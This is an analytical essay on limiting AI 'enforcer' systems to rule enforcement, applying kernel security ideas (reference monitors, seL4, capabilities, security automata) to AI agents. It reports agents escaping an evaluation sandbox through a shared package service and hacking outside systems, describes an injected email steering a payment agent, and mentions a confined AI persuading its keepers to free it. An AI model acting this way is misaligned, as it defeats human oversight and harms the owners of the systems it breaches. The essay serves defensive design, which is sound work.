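# AI systems limited to enforcing rules among other agents

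## What a rule-enforcing AI would be, and the security ideas it borrows

A rule-enforcing AI, or *enforcer*, is a system with authority over other agents, and its only duty is to make them follow the rules for dealing with one another. The agents may be programs, other AI systems, companies or states. The enforcer does not set their goals or direct their work.

AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out through software tools, now pay bills, merge code and answer customers. Alhindi (2026) points out in *Taming AI Agents with seL4* that these agents hold real authority over their users' accounts, and that an attacker can steer them by planting text in what they read. Something has to hold them to limits, and an enforcer that did only this would be easier to accept than one that also decided what everybody should be doing. But agents will defeat,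 deceive or bypass a weak enforcer, so it has to be stronger than all of them in whatever way matters. This raises the question of whether a system that strong can keep to enforcing the rules of interaction, or will sooner or later end up deciding what the agents do as well.

### An accounts office

A small firm's accounts office could have AI agents do its paperwork, a setting Alhindi used for a working team of agents. One agent would read the suppliers' email, a second would check invoices against the firm's orders, a third would approve payments, and a fourth would make them.

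An enforcer in this office needs very few rules. For example, only the payment agent may instruct the bank, and only for a payment that the approval agent has approved. If an email contains a hidden instruction to pay a stranger's account (a trick security researchers call *prompt injection*) and the mail agent tries to obey, the enforcer blocks the transfer because the mail agent has no right to call the bank. It would also block a sensible payment from the mail agent, because it doesn't judge whether the firm ought to pay.

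Unlike the enforcer, a planner, a manager and a ruler all have to judge what is good for the firm. A planner works out the order in which to pay the bills so that the cash lasts until the end of the month. A manager hands out the work, judges how well each agent does it and replaces the bad ones. A ruler decides what the firm is for and can rewrite any rule, including the rules that bind the ruler.

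That restraint means the enforcer will miss some problems that a manager might have caught. If the approval agent approves a false invoice, the firm loses the money even though every agent has kept the rules. The firm will be tempted to make the enforcer catch such problems as well, but the enforcer would then be judging invoices and starting to act as a manager.

People have proposed enforcers at two different scales. The small one is software that sits between an organisation's AI agents and the tools they use. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes a layer that controls all of an agent's access to models, tools and stored data, and *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) extends the checking to every step of an agent's reasoning loop. The large one is a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field, that polices states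 and other AIs and leaves everything else to them. Its advocates often call it a night-watchman. The two have the same basic design, but a firm's owner can switch off the small enforcer and rewrite its rules, while nobody would be able to do that to an enforcer that can overpower states.

### What a kernel does

Every laptop and phone already contains a fairly good enforcer, the *kernel*, which is the part of an operating system that runs with full privilege over the machine. It divides memory and processor time among programs that can't be assumed to be trustworthy and keeps them apart, applying the same rules to a spreadsheet as to a game.

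The kernel's power comes from the processor. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial by Saltzer and Schroeder that security engineers still cite, explains the simplest arrangement. Whenever a program reads or writes memory, the hardware compares the address with two numbers that mark where the program's own area begins and how far it extends. If the address lies outside that area, the access fails. A program could escape by changing the two numbers, so the processor also keeps a bit that shows whether the running code is privileged. The instruction that changes the numbers works only while that bit is on. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that simultaneously hands control to the kernel, at an entry point the kernel's designers chose.

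An ordinary program never runs with privilege. It can only request something from the kernel and wait. In this sense the kernel lies beneath every program, and even a brilliantly written program can't get around it unless the hardware or the kernel contains a mistake. To leave less room for mistakes, some designers build a *microkernel*, which keeps only the few mechanisms that cannot work outside it. The computer scientist Jochen Liedtke made this test for what belongs in the kernel famous.

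The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for the rules to hold, including the kernel, the hardware and the configuration files. "Trusted" means that if one of these parts fails, nothing else will keep the rules in force. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, includes the operating system, the isolation machinery and the written policy in the trusted computing base for AI agents, but excludes the AI model because it treats the model as a possible attacker.

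A *capability* is an unforgeable reference to an object together with the right to use it in stated ways. (The word does not refer here to an AI model's abilities.) Saltzer and Schroeder compare it to a ticket. In the office, the payment agent holds a capability for the bank's payment function. The mail agent has no such capability and cannot create one, so it cannot make a payment, however persuasive the email is.

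*Least privilege* is the principle that each program or agent should hold only the authority its job needs. It limits the damage from an accident and leaves fewer programs to examine afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adapts the principle to AI agents. It proposes that permissions should match the current task and change with it, and that any increase should need explicit authorisation. This is difficult because, as Parisel (2026) observes in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, an agent with no access to some records may still have the authority to approve somebody else's access, and it can also reach things through other agents that it influences. For example, a review that checks permissions one at a time will find nothing wrong with a mail agent that cannot make payments, even though the text it passes along may persuade the approval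 agent to approve one.

Operating-system designers also separate *mechanism*, the means of enforcing a decision, from *policy*, the choice of what to allow. A locksmith supplies the mechanism, and the householder sets the policy by deciding which relatives get a key. The limited enforcer depends on this division more than on anything else, because an enforcer that chooses what to allow is a kind of manager or ruler. In *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a user, administrator or developer sets the policy, and nothing the agent reads can make it more permissive. The paper concedes that the division is hard to maintain, because people give agents tasks in ordinary language, which somebody or something has to turn into precise permissions. If another AI model does this, there is no exact specification to check the result against.

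### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported an expert panel's findings on what that would take. The panel assumed a malicious user with legitimate access who could write and run any program. Existing systems could not stop such a user, and every known attempt by a team of hired attackers to break into one of these systems had succeeded. Anderson added that even a failed attempt would leave the system's security unknown.

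The report's central idea is the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempted access against a table and allows or refuses it before it takes effect. The table has a row for every user or program and a column for every file, device or program they might use. Each cell lists what that user or program may do with that item: read, write, execute, or nothing. An outside authority fills in the table.

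Anderson set three requirements for a real monitor:

1. It must be tamper-proof. If a hostile program can alter the monitor, the monitor's decisions are worthless.
2. Every access must go through it. If some programs can skip the check, they become part of the security apparatus and have to meet the other two requirements themselves.
3. It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in all cases, and there is no basis for certifying the system.

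Meeting one of the requirements can make another harder to meet, as Anderson's own example shows. On a Honeywell mainframe running the GCOS III operating system, the hardware confined each user's program to its own memory. To read a file or print a page, though, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with that confinement switched off, so many accesses escaped the check. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would close this gap, but the monitor would then contain between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse. Declaring more software part of the monitor can always close a gap, but it also makes the monitor larger.

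The second requirement is now called *complete mediation*, and an incident in July 2026 shows how it can fail. OpenAI was running agents in internal evaluations, with some safeguards off and no direct internet access. The agents could still use a shared service that fetched software packages and could send requests to the internet on their behalf. They reached the internet through this service, broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a failure to apply the old principles, and rejects the conclusion that external limits cannot contain strong models. That seems right, but complete mediation requires somebody to find every path before the agents do, which gets harder as the agents get better at searching.

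### Principles for building one

Saltzer and Schroeder adopted the requirement for complete mediation as part of a longer list of design principles. They offered principles because nobody knew how to build a large system without flaws, and they wanted designers to treat a violated principle as a warning sign. The following principles matter most for an enforcer, with the accounts office as an example.

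| Principle | What it asks | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| Economy of mechanism | Keep the protection machinery simple and small | One person can read all the enforcing code |
| Fail-safe defaults | Refuse whatever nobody has expressly permitted | A new agent starts with no rights |
| Complete mediation | Check every access to every object | No payment reaches the bank by a side door |
| Separation of privilege | Require two keys for a sensitive act | One agent approves, another pays |
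| Least privilege | Grant only what the job needs | The mail agent can read mail and cannot pay |
| Least common mechanism | Let users share as little machinery as possible | Agents have no common notebook through which planted text could spread |
| Psychological acceptability | Make the safe way the easy way for people | Staff understand what they approve |
| Compromise recording | Keep a reliable record that reveals a breach | No agent can alter the ledger |

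A protection mechanism should be small because only line-by-line inspection will reveal its holes. Honest users do not try forbidden things, so a system can run for years without anyone noticing a hole. Fail-safe defaults, which deny access unless it is explicitly permitted, make mistakes easier to notice. A mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions usually lets something through unnoticed. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot use to get in.

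This principle is hard to apply to the large-scale enforcer. A kernel starts with no permissions and adds them, whereas laws for people and states mostly allow whatever they do not forbid. A peacekeeping AI that left states free apart from a few prohibitions would have to work from a list of forbidden actions, and so would give up one of the better protections that Saltzer and Schroeder describe.

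### From programs to artificial minds

Writers around the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit concerned with future technologies, did much to extend security ideas from kernels to advanced AI. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann expect that knowledge of how to build human-level AI will spread, and that some people will release what they build. In their view, the only limits on such AIs will then be the mechanisms other systems use to keep interactions within agreed rules. Those mechanisms are only as secure as the computers they run on, so secure computing has to come first. Their best example is seL4, a microkernel of about 10,000 lines with a mathematical proof of its security.

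Formal proof is especially attractive when the attacker may be cleverer than the defender. If no sequence of requests to the kernel can produce a forbidden access, then, as Peterson and colleagues point out, security does not depend on the attacker's intelligence. They also note that the guarantee can fail if the chip does not behave as its mathematical model does, or if the manufacturer has built in a backdoor. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also worried that a confined superintelligence might persuade its keepers to let it out. Peterson and colleagues give only a thin answer to this, saying that such gullibility seems implausible to them and that experiments might help.

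Peterson and colleagues argue that we should ask whether there must be a ruler at all, rather than "Who should rule?" Instead of a single powerful enforcer, they want many AIs, with different owners and purposes, to hold one another in check. A later chapter, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, uses seL4 as the model of a framework with a few fixed rules that lets specialist programs cooperate, in contrast to a central planner. But for defence against physical attack, Peterson and colleagues propose a network of watchers that also watch each other, and they expect it to hold "an effective monopoly of force". They open with James Madison's remark that a government must first control the governed and then be obliged "to control itself", and the second requirement is the hard part for any enforcer, whether it is one system or many.

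The comparison with a kernel is weak when applied to states. The processor gives a kernel control over every program. An office can imitate this fairly well by letting its agents reach the bank, the files and the network only through the enforcer. But states have their own territory, computers and weapons, and no hardware gives an enforcer control over them. The enforcer would have to win that control and keep it, perhaps by outthinking everyone else.

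The comparison is therefore useful only if it provides four things that an enforcer needs. The first is a small core, since nobody can check a large one. The second is a set of rules that it can apply to the actions it sees, such as "no payment without approval", which probably excludes rules like "no dishonest invoices". The third is a proof that the core upholds those rules whatever the agents try, because Anderson's point about failed attacks matters more when the attackers are getting smarter. The fourth is some resistance to pressure to grow, such as when a false invoice goes through and the firm asks why the enforcer did not stop it.

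## What belongs inside the enforcer, and what keeping it small achieves

A designer who wants a small core needs a test for what goes into it. *On µ-Kernel Construction* (Liedtke, 1995) proposes one for operating systems. A function may stay in the kernel only if moving it out would make the required system impossible to build. Everything else runs as an ordinary program, without the kernel's privileges. Such a program is called a *server* if it does something for other programs, such as storing their files.

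This is a strict test. Liedtke's criterion is "functionality, not performance", so a function doesn't qualify just because it is useful to every program or would run faster inside the kernel. Gernot Heiser, who led the team that built seL4, admits in *seL4 Design Principles* (2020) that every kernel he has seen breaks the rule at least a bit. No one can prove that a kernel is as small as it could be because, as Liedtke noted, there is no agreed way to measure this.

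### Why competing implementations matter

Liedtke equates moving a function out of the kernel with "permitting competing implementations". Every program has to use the kernel's single version of a function, but several versions can run at once if the function is moved outside. Liedtke describes two memory managers on one computer, each managing its own part of the memory. One could reserve fixed areas for a video player that mustn't stutter, while the other divides its memory among ordinary programs.

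To decide whether a function must stay in the kernel, a designer can imagine that each program picks its own version of it, and that a hostile program picks the most harmful one. A program that picks a bad file server loses only its own files, so file storage can leave the kernel. The boundaries between programs' memory must stay, because a hostile program would pick a version with no boundaries and read every other program's memory.

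This matters even more when the core governs AI agents or companies. Whoever writes a function that everybody has to use decides for everybody. An agent's owner who dislikes one file server can switch to another, but nobody subject to the core can switch cores. Keeping a function out of the core therefore limits the enforcer's power as well as the number of its mistakes.

### What L4 and seL4 keep

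Liedtke built a kernel called L4 on these lines, and seL4 is its descendant. He started from two demands. A programmer must be able to write a subsystem that no other subsystem can disturb, and others must be able to reach it over a channel that nobody can corrupt or listen to. He also assumed that some of the programs are not trustworthy. Four things then have to stay in the kernel:

- **Address spaces.** An address space is the memory that a program can reach. If programs could change their own, there would be no protection.
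- **Threads.** A thread is a running activity inside an address space. The kernel has to control any move to another address space, or a thread could simply walk through the wall.
- **Messages.** Once the kernel has walled programs off from each other, it has to provide a way across.
- **Identifiers.** A sender has to specify who gets the message, and the receiver has to know who sent it.

Device drivers (the programs that operate a disk or a screen), file systems, networking and the whole Unix interface became servers. In seL4, capabilities replace Liedtke's identifiers, so a program can send a message only if it holds a capability for the place where the receiver collects messages.

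seL4 also leaves out something that most kernels do for themselves. After it has started up, it never sets memory aside for its own records. A program that asks for a new address space must hand over the memory in which the kernel will keep track of it, so a malicious program can't exhaust the kernel's memory by making endless requests. Heiser, Klein and Andronick (2020) point out that the kernel doesn't even have a notion of a security policy. It upholds whatever distribution of capabilities the system's designer has chosen.

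Processor time has been harder to deal with. Every L4 kernel contains a scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, usually by a fixed rule in which the highest priority goes first and equals take turns. That rule is a policy, so by Liedtke's principle it shouldn't be in the kernel. *L4 Microkernels* (Heiser and Elphinstone, 2016), a review of twenty years of work on these systems, calls it "a gross heresy" and reports that every attempt to move scheduling out of the kernel had failed, usually because it made the system too slow. In a later version of seL4, programs hold processor time under a capability, and unprivileged software manages it.

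An enforcer over AI agents would face the same problem. Several programs can use different parts of a memory at once, but a processor core can run only one thread at a time, so something has to choose which thread runs. If ten agents are waiting for one model, the enforcer that runs the queue has to decide which goes first, even if its designers wanted it to set no policy.

### How small kernels became fast

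In the early 1990s many people thought microkernels were a failed idea. In a conventional system, a program that wants a file makes one call to the kernel and gets one return. In a microkernel system, it sends a message to the file server and waits for a reply. This makes the processor switch into or out of privileged mode four times instead of two, and change address spaces twice.

A one-way message typically took about 100 microseconds (millionths of a second), which was too slow, so designers began moving services back into the kernel. *The Jury Is In* (Biggs, Lee and Heiser, 2018) gives an example of what the performance problems led to: IBM's Workplace OS, a microkernel system that failed at a cost of $2 billion.

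L4 showed that earlier microkernels were slow because of how they had been built. In *From L3 to seL4*, Elphinstone and Heiser (2013) compare it with Mach, the best-known microkernel of the time, on the same 50-megahertz processor. A short message took 115 microseconds under Mach and 5 under L4. They attribute Mach's slowness to its cache footprint, meaning that the kernel took up too much of the small, fast memory beside the processor, a problem L4 reduced by being smaller.

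Biggs and colleagues put a typical round trip under L4 at 500 to 800 clock cycles, a fraction of a microsecond on modern hardware. The designer of an agent enforcer therefore has little reason to move duties into the core to save time. An AI agent often takes a second or more to choose its next step, long enough for several million of these round trips. Speed would become a serious objection to a small core again only if each check needed its own model.

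### What the designers changed their minds about

Liedtke's original L4 kernel included several features that his successors removed. One of them looks a lot like a natural design for teams of AI agents. L4 grouped programs into "clans", each with a "chief". Programs in the same clan could message each other freely, but the kernel redirected any message that crossed the clan's boundary to the chief, which could inspect and block it.

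Liedtke argued that this added almost no overhead, because the kernel needed only two extra ticks to check whether a message was crossing a boundary. But each redirection added two messages to a round trip. The strict hierarchy was also awkward to work with, and designers who wanted tight control ended up giving every program its own chief. Heiser and Elphinstone think it was probably the feature that people building on L4 cursed most. Many versions of L4 left it out, and so had no control over messages until capabilities provided a direct way to specify who could send to whom.

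Designers removed other features for different reasons. The original kernel could copy very large messages, but if part of the memory was missing, it had to stop partway and rely on an outside program before it could finish. Programs rarely needed to copy such large messages, since they could share memory instead. Senders could also set a time limit for a message, from a millisecond to weeks. Nobody found a good way to choose the limit, and in practice people used only zero and infinity.

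Liedtke was especially proud of a scheme that let any program pass on memory it had received, while the kernel recorded every transfer. In the systems Heiser and Elphinstone's group examined, those records took up between a quarter and a half of the kernel's memory. seL4 replaced the scheme, but two other L4 kernels have kept it.

Liedtke's kernel included clans and large messages, though neither should have passed his own test for what belongs in a kernel. He knew in 1995 that clans were not part of the minimal set, and large messages offered speed rather than new functionality. It seems that even he needed years of other people's experience to see what his test excluded, and designers of agent enforcers have had much less time.

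### How small they stayed

According to Biggs and colleagues, L4 kernels grew only from about 6,000 lines of code to 9,000 in 20 years, while Linux reached 26 million. The detailed counts in Heiser and Elphinstone vary more. The original L4 kernel had 6,400 lines, and the version of seL4 they measured had 10,200. But Pistachio, which Liedtke's students wrote, had 23,000, and Fiasco.OC, which had supported most versions of the L4 interface over the years, had 37,600.

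Liedtke wrote in assembly language, where a line is roughly one machine instruction, whereas seL4 is almost entirely in C, where a line can do more. This difference doesn't matter much, because seL4 compiles to only about 9,000 instructions.

So the L4 family did not stay small automatically. The seL4 team had an unusually strong reason to refuse additions, since any change to the kernel meant revising its correctness proof. Heiser estimates that the effort needed for such a proof grows roughly with the square of the amount of code, so doubling the kernel would require about four times the effort.

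### Six duties for an agent enforcer

The accounts office shows how the test applies to an enforcer over AI agents. Suppose the firm requires that agents that may be hostile can share its tools safely, and that no payment reaches the bank without approval. Six duties are candidates for the core.

| Duty | If each agent could pick its own version | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Isolating agents from one another | A hostile agent picks a version with no walls | Core |
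| Establishing who is calling | The mail agent picks a service that vouches for it as the approval agent | Core |
| Delivering messages | A hostile agent picks a carrier that alters approvals on the way | Core |
| Judging content | An agent with a poor filter reads more rubbish but still can't make an unapproved payment | Outside |
| Settling disputes | Agents take a disputed invoice to whichever arbiter their owners have agreed on | Outside |
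| Setting goals | Each agent follows its own instructions | Outside |

Only the most basic form of message delivery has to be in the core. Software outside it can handle queues, formats and translation. Some of the work of identifying senders could also move out if the agents ran on different companies' computers and signed their messages cryptographically. Liedtke considered cryptographic signing for programs on one machine and rejected it because it was far too slow and the programs had to trust the kernel anyway.

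An arbiter outside the core still needs a way to enforce its rulings. The core can provide one without any information about the dispute. For example, the firm could give the arbiter the only capability that releases a disputed payment.

Even the check that a payment matches an approval can sit outside the core. The payment agent could reach the bank through a small separate program, a payment gate, which holds the only capability for the bank and compares each request with the approvals it has received. Another department could run a different gate with different rules. If the payment gate has a bug, the firm may pay bills that nobody approved, so the gate still has to be correct. But the bug can't affect the mail or the personnel files, because the gate has no access to them.

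All of these answers depend on what the firm requires. Suppose it loses money to a false invoice and decides that from now on no agent may pay one. If agents could pick their own judges of invoices, one might pick a judge that approves false ones, so judging content has to move into the core. If the firm also requires every dispute to end in a single binding ruling, agents can't use competing arbiters, and settling disputes moves in as well. If it requires the agents to maximize their combined earnings, something has to coordinate their goals. That addition also passes Liedtke's test, like the other two, even though it turns the enforcer into a manager.

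The core can shrink in the same way. If the agents trusted each other completely, the firm wouldn't need to isolate them, and there might be nothing left to put in a core. Liedtke got definite answers because he had already assumed that some programs were untrustworthy. In *seL4 Design Principles*, Heiser adds that the kernel has to support a very large class of systems, and that this aim stops minimality from reducing it to nothing.

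A promise to give an enforcer only the "minimum necessary" powers therefore means very little unless someone specifies what they are necessary for. Heiser argues that a kernel is responsible for stopping others from harming you without authorisation, but isn't responsible for stopping you from harming yourself. By that standard, the enforcer should stop the mail agent from getting access to the bank, but it isn't responsible for stopping the firm's own approval agent from accepting a false invoice.

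### Counting the faults

A smaller core should contain fewer mistakes. Biggs and colleagues cite estimates of 0.5 faults per thousand lines for the best code and 6 on average. At the lower rate, the 26 million lines of Linux would contain about 13,000 faults, and a 9,000-line kernel would contain four or five.

Heiser (2015), in a set of lecture slides, estimates that 10% to 25% of operating-system bugs are security problems. That would leave Linux with 1,300 to 3,250 of them and the small kernel with about one, or perhaps none. The slides also give a higher fault rate of 2 to 5 per thousand lines for code with normal quality checks. At those rates, Linux would have 52,000 to 130,000 faults and the small kernel would have 18 to 45, of which about two to eleven would be security problems. A small kernel that nobody has verified could therefore easily have a security flaw.

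The calculation assumes the same fault rate for both kernels, so the ratio of their estimated faults is just the ratio of their line counts, nearly 2,900 to 1. This overstates the microkernel's advantage for two reasons. Much of the Linux source consists of drivers, and any one computer uses only a few of them. Also, the file systems and drivers that Liedtke moved out of the kernel still have faults, although an attacker gains less by exploiting one there.

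The better argument for a small core is that people can hope to remove all its faults. In *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* (2018), Heiser puts the original verification of seL4 at about 12 person-years. If the effort grows with the square of the code's size, verifying 26 million lines the same way would take about 100 million person-years. Better tools will reduce both figures, but the small kernel will keep its advantage as long as the effort grows faster than the code.

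Leaving faults in a large trusted base is also getting more dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models with their safeguards off broke into a simulated company network in every completed run, through routes that nobody had planted for them.

### What a different structure would have prevented

Biggs and colleagues studied how much a microkernel would help against real flaws. They took all 115 Linux flaws that a public database rated as critical in late 2017, meaning at least 9 out of 10 on a standard severity scale. For each one, they asked what an attacker could have done if the same functions had run as separate servers on seL4.

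The answer depends on the victim, so they imagined a security-critical application with no bugs of its own. It needed a network connection, stored files and a display. Two authors rated each flaw independently, and the third settled their disagreements. Three flaws had too little information to classify, which left 112.

| Result on a microkernel | Flaws | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliminated by structure alone | 33 | 29% | A bug in a driver for wireless USB devices, which the application doesn't use |
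| Eliminated if the kernel is also verified | 12 | 11% | A mistake in managing memory pages, which any kernel has to do itself |
| Reduced to the loss of a service | 19 | 17% | An attack that crashes the network software |
| Still able to expose or alter data | 43 | 38% | Control of the graphics processor, which lets an attacker fake what the user sees |
| Unaffected | 5 | 4% | A touchscreen driver flaw that lets an attacker replace the phone's firmware |

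Structure alone would have eliminated 29% of the flaws, and structure with a verified kernel 40%. Ninety-six percent would no longer have been critical, but that includes the 43 flaws that would still have let an attacker read or change the application's data. They no longer count as critical because the attacker wouldn't get control of the whole machine, though the application's owner may be little better off.

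Those 43 are a warning for agent enforcers too, because isolation gives an agent little protection against a service it relies on. If the approval agent reads invoices through a document viewer that an attacker controls, it may approve a payment of £50,000 believing it is £500, even though every message came from the right sender and went to the right place.

A serious limitation of the study is that its system is hypothetical. Biggs and colleagues assumed an operating system that ran on seL4, had all of Linux's functions and was properly divided into servers. They also assumed that applications would protect themselves where they could, for instance by encrypting their files so that a hijacked file server couldn't read them. They call this a best case and accept that most existing applications would fall short of it. Because they started from known Linux flaws, they could not count any new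 ones people would introduce while building the replacement.

A reader of *Microkernels Really Do Improve Security* asked whether the design might create new ways to attack a system. Heiser replied that he didn't see how a better architecture could do that. He conceded that the benefits might be overestimated if a real system proved harder to keep modular than expected, but he thought the risk was low because people already had plenty of experience with such systems.

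Heiser is not a neutral judge, because the study came from the group that built seL4. His two co-authors were undergraduates, and he concluded from the study that using systems like Linux for safety-critical work was "professional malpractice". The ratings are also hard to check. The paper does not report how often the two raters disagreed. Its text gives one file-system flaw as an example of mere loss of service, but its table lists that flaw as a threat to data as well. When a reader later asked why two USB flaws had received different ratings, Heiser answered that the details were difficult to reconstruct after more than five years.

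None of this is likely to overturn the main result. Biggs and colleagues put the statistical uncertainty at about nine percentage points, so even at the low end a verified microkernel would eliminate around 31% of critical flaws. The reasoning behind the 29% is also simple, since a driver that the application never uses and that can't access the application's memory can't do it much harm. I trust the 40% as a rough estimate of what a well-built system could achieve, and put less weight on the 96%.

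### What to count as trusted

A Linux application depends on the entire kernel, because a fault in any part of the kernel can give an attacker the whole machine. On a microkernel, an application's trusted computing base depends on which servers it uses and what it relies on them for. An application that encrypts and signs everything it sends doesn't have to trust the network software with its secrets, although that software can still block delivery. The size of the trusted computing base can therefore only be given for a particular program and a particular rule, not for the system as a whole.

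In the office, the rule that no payment goes out without approval depends on the kernel, the payment gate, the hardware and the list of who holds which capability. It doesn't depend on the mail agent or on the approval agent's judgement, since it only requires that the approval really came from the approval agent. A rule that no false invoice gets paid would also depend on that agent's judgement, so the trusted computing base would include a language model.

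The number of lines of code is a poor measure of how much has to be trusted. The list of capabilities may be only a page long, but one wrong entry could give the mail agent access to the bank, and a correct kernel would enforce the mistake. *seL4 Design Principles* explicitly makes the system's designer responsible for ensuring that only trustworthy software gets dangerous tools. The unprivileged programs that manage memory for seL4 also have to be trustworthy, but the kernel's 9,000 lines don't include them.

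Drivers can also make a kernel's size misleading. Some devices read and write memory directly, bypassing the checks that the processor applies to programs. Before chips included a separate unit to control this, a driver for such a device had to be trusted even if it ran outside the kernel. As Heiser and Elphinstone admit, that cancelled most of the benefit of moving it out, because the kernel shrank without reducing the amount of code that could break the rules. The touchscreen flaw in the 2018 study shows that the problem can survive in other forms, since the driver needed access to an internal connection that an attacker could also use to rewrite the firmware.

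Line count can overstate how much code the whole system depends on. To run an ordinary operating system such as Linux inside a protected compartment, seL4 needs an extra program of about 20,000 lines, more than twice the size of the kernel. But each compartment has its own copy, and a fault in one copy can't break the isolation of the other compartments. Only the software inside the same compartment depends on that copy.

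Line counts are least informative for a trained model. The code that runs a language model can be quite short, but the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set by training. Nobody can check those numbers one by one for mistakes, and there is no fault rate per thousand of them. This is a good reason to keep the model out of the trusted computing base, as *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* does, wherever the rule allows. But if the firm insists on a rule against false invoices, it must trust some judge of invoices, and a verified kernel underneath can only guarantee that the judge's decision reaches the payment gate unaltered.

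## Rules that can be enforced by watching actions

The payment gate in the accounts office can stop a payment that nobody approved, but it can't make the firm pay its bills, and a cleverer gate couldn't either. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies the rules that can be enforced by a monitor that can only watch a program's actions and stop the program. They exclude many rules that people care about.

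### Safety and liveness

Schneider's monitor checks each action just before it takes effect, and either allows it or halts the program. Its decision can depend on everything the program has done so far, but not on what the program will do next or would have done with different inputs. Kernels, firewalls and Anderson's reference monitor all work roughly like this.

A *trace* is the list of actions in one run, in order, such as "read email, approve invoice 17, pay invoice 17". If a monitor of this kind is to enforce a rule, three things have to be true of the rule:

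- It judges each trace by itself, since the monitor never sees more than one.
- Once a trace has broken the rule, nothing that happens later can repair it. Otherwise the monitor would have to let the violation through in the hope of a repair, and the program might stop before making one.
- Every violation shows after a finite number of actions. Otherwise there is no moment at which to halt.

Rules that meet all three conditions are *safety properties*, which the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described as rules requiring that nothing bad happens. A set P of permitted traces is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into a trace in P. P is a *liveness property* if every finite beginning of a trace can be continued into a trace in P.

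"No payment without approval" is a safety property, because an unapproved payment breaks it permanently. "Every request is eventually answered" is a liveness property, because even a supplier who has waited a year could still get an answer. Many ordinary rules combine the two, and Schneider and Bowen Alpern proved in the 1980s that every rule about single traces is a safety property combined with a liveness property. "Pay each bill exactly once", for instance, means never paying it twice (safety) and eventually paying it (liveness). A monitor that can only halt programs can enforce the safety part.

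### An automaton for approvals

Schneider writes safety rules as *security automata*. An automaton has states, which record whatever matters about the past, and transitions, which give the next state for each action. If the current state has no transition for an action, the monitor stops the program before the action happens. Schneider's smallest example forbids sending messages after reading a file, and needs two states. In the starting state, "no file read", every action is allowed, and reading a file leads to the state "file read", which has no transition for sending.

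The office needs a slightly larger automaton for the rule "no payment without earlier approval by a different agent".

1. **Actions.** Agent *a* can approve payment *p*, or make payment *p*. Here *p* includes the invoice number, the payee and the amount, so an approval for £500 doesn't cover £50,000. Every other action counts as "other".
2. **States.** The monitor has to remember who approved what, so each state is a list of pairs (agent, payment). The list is empty at the start.
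3. **Transitions.** An approval adds a pair to the list. Other actions leave the list alone. Agent *a* can make payment *p* only if the list contains *p* paired with some agent other than *a*.

In the following run, the payment agent tries to approve its own payment.

| Action | List before the action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mail agent reads an email | Empty | Allowed |
| Approval agent approves invoice 16 | Empty | Allowed; adds (approval agent, 16) |
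| Payment agent pays invoice 16 | (approval agent, 16) | Allowed |
| Payment agent approves invoice 17 | (approval agent, 16) | Allowed; adds (payment agent, 17) |
| Payment agent tries to pay invoice 17 | (approval agent, 16), (payment agent, 17) | Refused: nobody else has approved 17 |

The monitor lets the payment agent approve invoice 17 because the rule covers only payments. At the last step, Schneider's monitor would halt the program. It could instead report the refusal and let the agent try something else, but he shows that this option doesn't let a monitor enforce any more rules.

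This automaton would let the payment agent pay invoice 16 again, since the old approval stays on the list after the first payment. The rule as worded allows that, but if the firm wants each approval to count only once, a payment has to delete the matching pairs. Schneider adds that the automaton also depends on complete mediation, so its list of actions has to include every way money can leave the firm.

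Monitors for AI agents already use this kind of memory. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tries to issue a refund before checking the return receipt. The refund request may be perfectly well formed, and the monitor blocks it because of what is missing earlier in the trace. Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proves a version of Schneider's result for gates that decide before an agent takes an irreversible action. If the gate has correct answers to the factual questions in its rules, it can enforce exactly those safety properties that its memory can keep track of, such as a daily limit on transfers to each recipient. (Whether an email contains personal information is a matter of judgement, and needs a different treatment.)

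Several small monitors can also enforce all their rules together if each can veto an action. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) tested two such monitors on a scripted workflow for repairing computer systems. One allowed a repair only if someone had approved it within the last six steps and the system had saved a checkpoint within the last three. The other read the text of outgoing reports but had no record of approvals. Each monitor caught errors that the other missed.

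### Deadlines

Suppose the firm requires the office to answer every supplier's request. The monitor can't enforce this rule, because there is never a moment when the office has definitely broken it. Adding a deadline creates such a moment. "No request waits for more than ten actions" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it by halting the office after ten actions without an answer. The office never takes the eleventh action that would break the rule, but the supplier still has no answer.

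If the deadline is ten minutes, halting doesn't achieve even that, because the clock keeps running after the office stops. Schneider gives this as an example of a safety property that the kind of monitor he describes can't enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) generalises the point by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as a tick of the clock. A monitor can enforce "no login for three minutes after a failure" by refusing logins during that time, but it can't enforce "deliver within three minutes of a request", because it can't stop the clock from passing the deadline.

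A designer can sometimes get around this by tying the duty to a later action that the monitor does control. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces rules on AI agents' tool use, includes an example where an agent must validate certain files before handing them on. A monitor can't ensure that the agent ever validates a file, but it can block the hand-off of each file until the agent has validated it. The office could likewise refuse to start on new invoices while an old request is unanswered. That would put pressure on the agents to answer, though they might still send a useless answer or none.

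### Private records and outgoing mail

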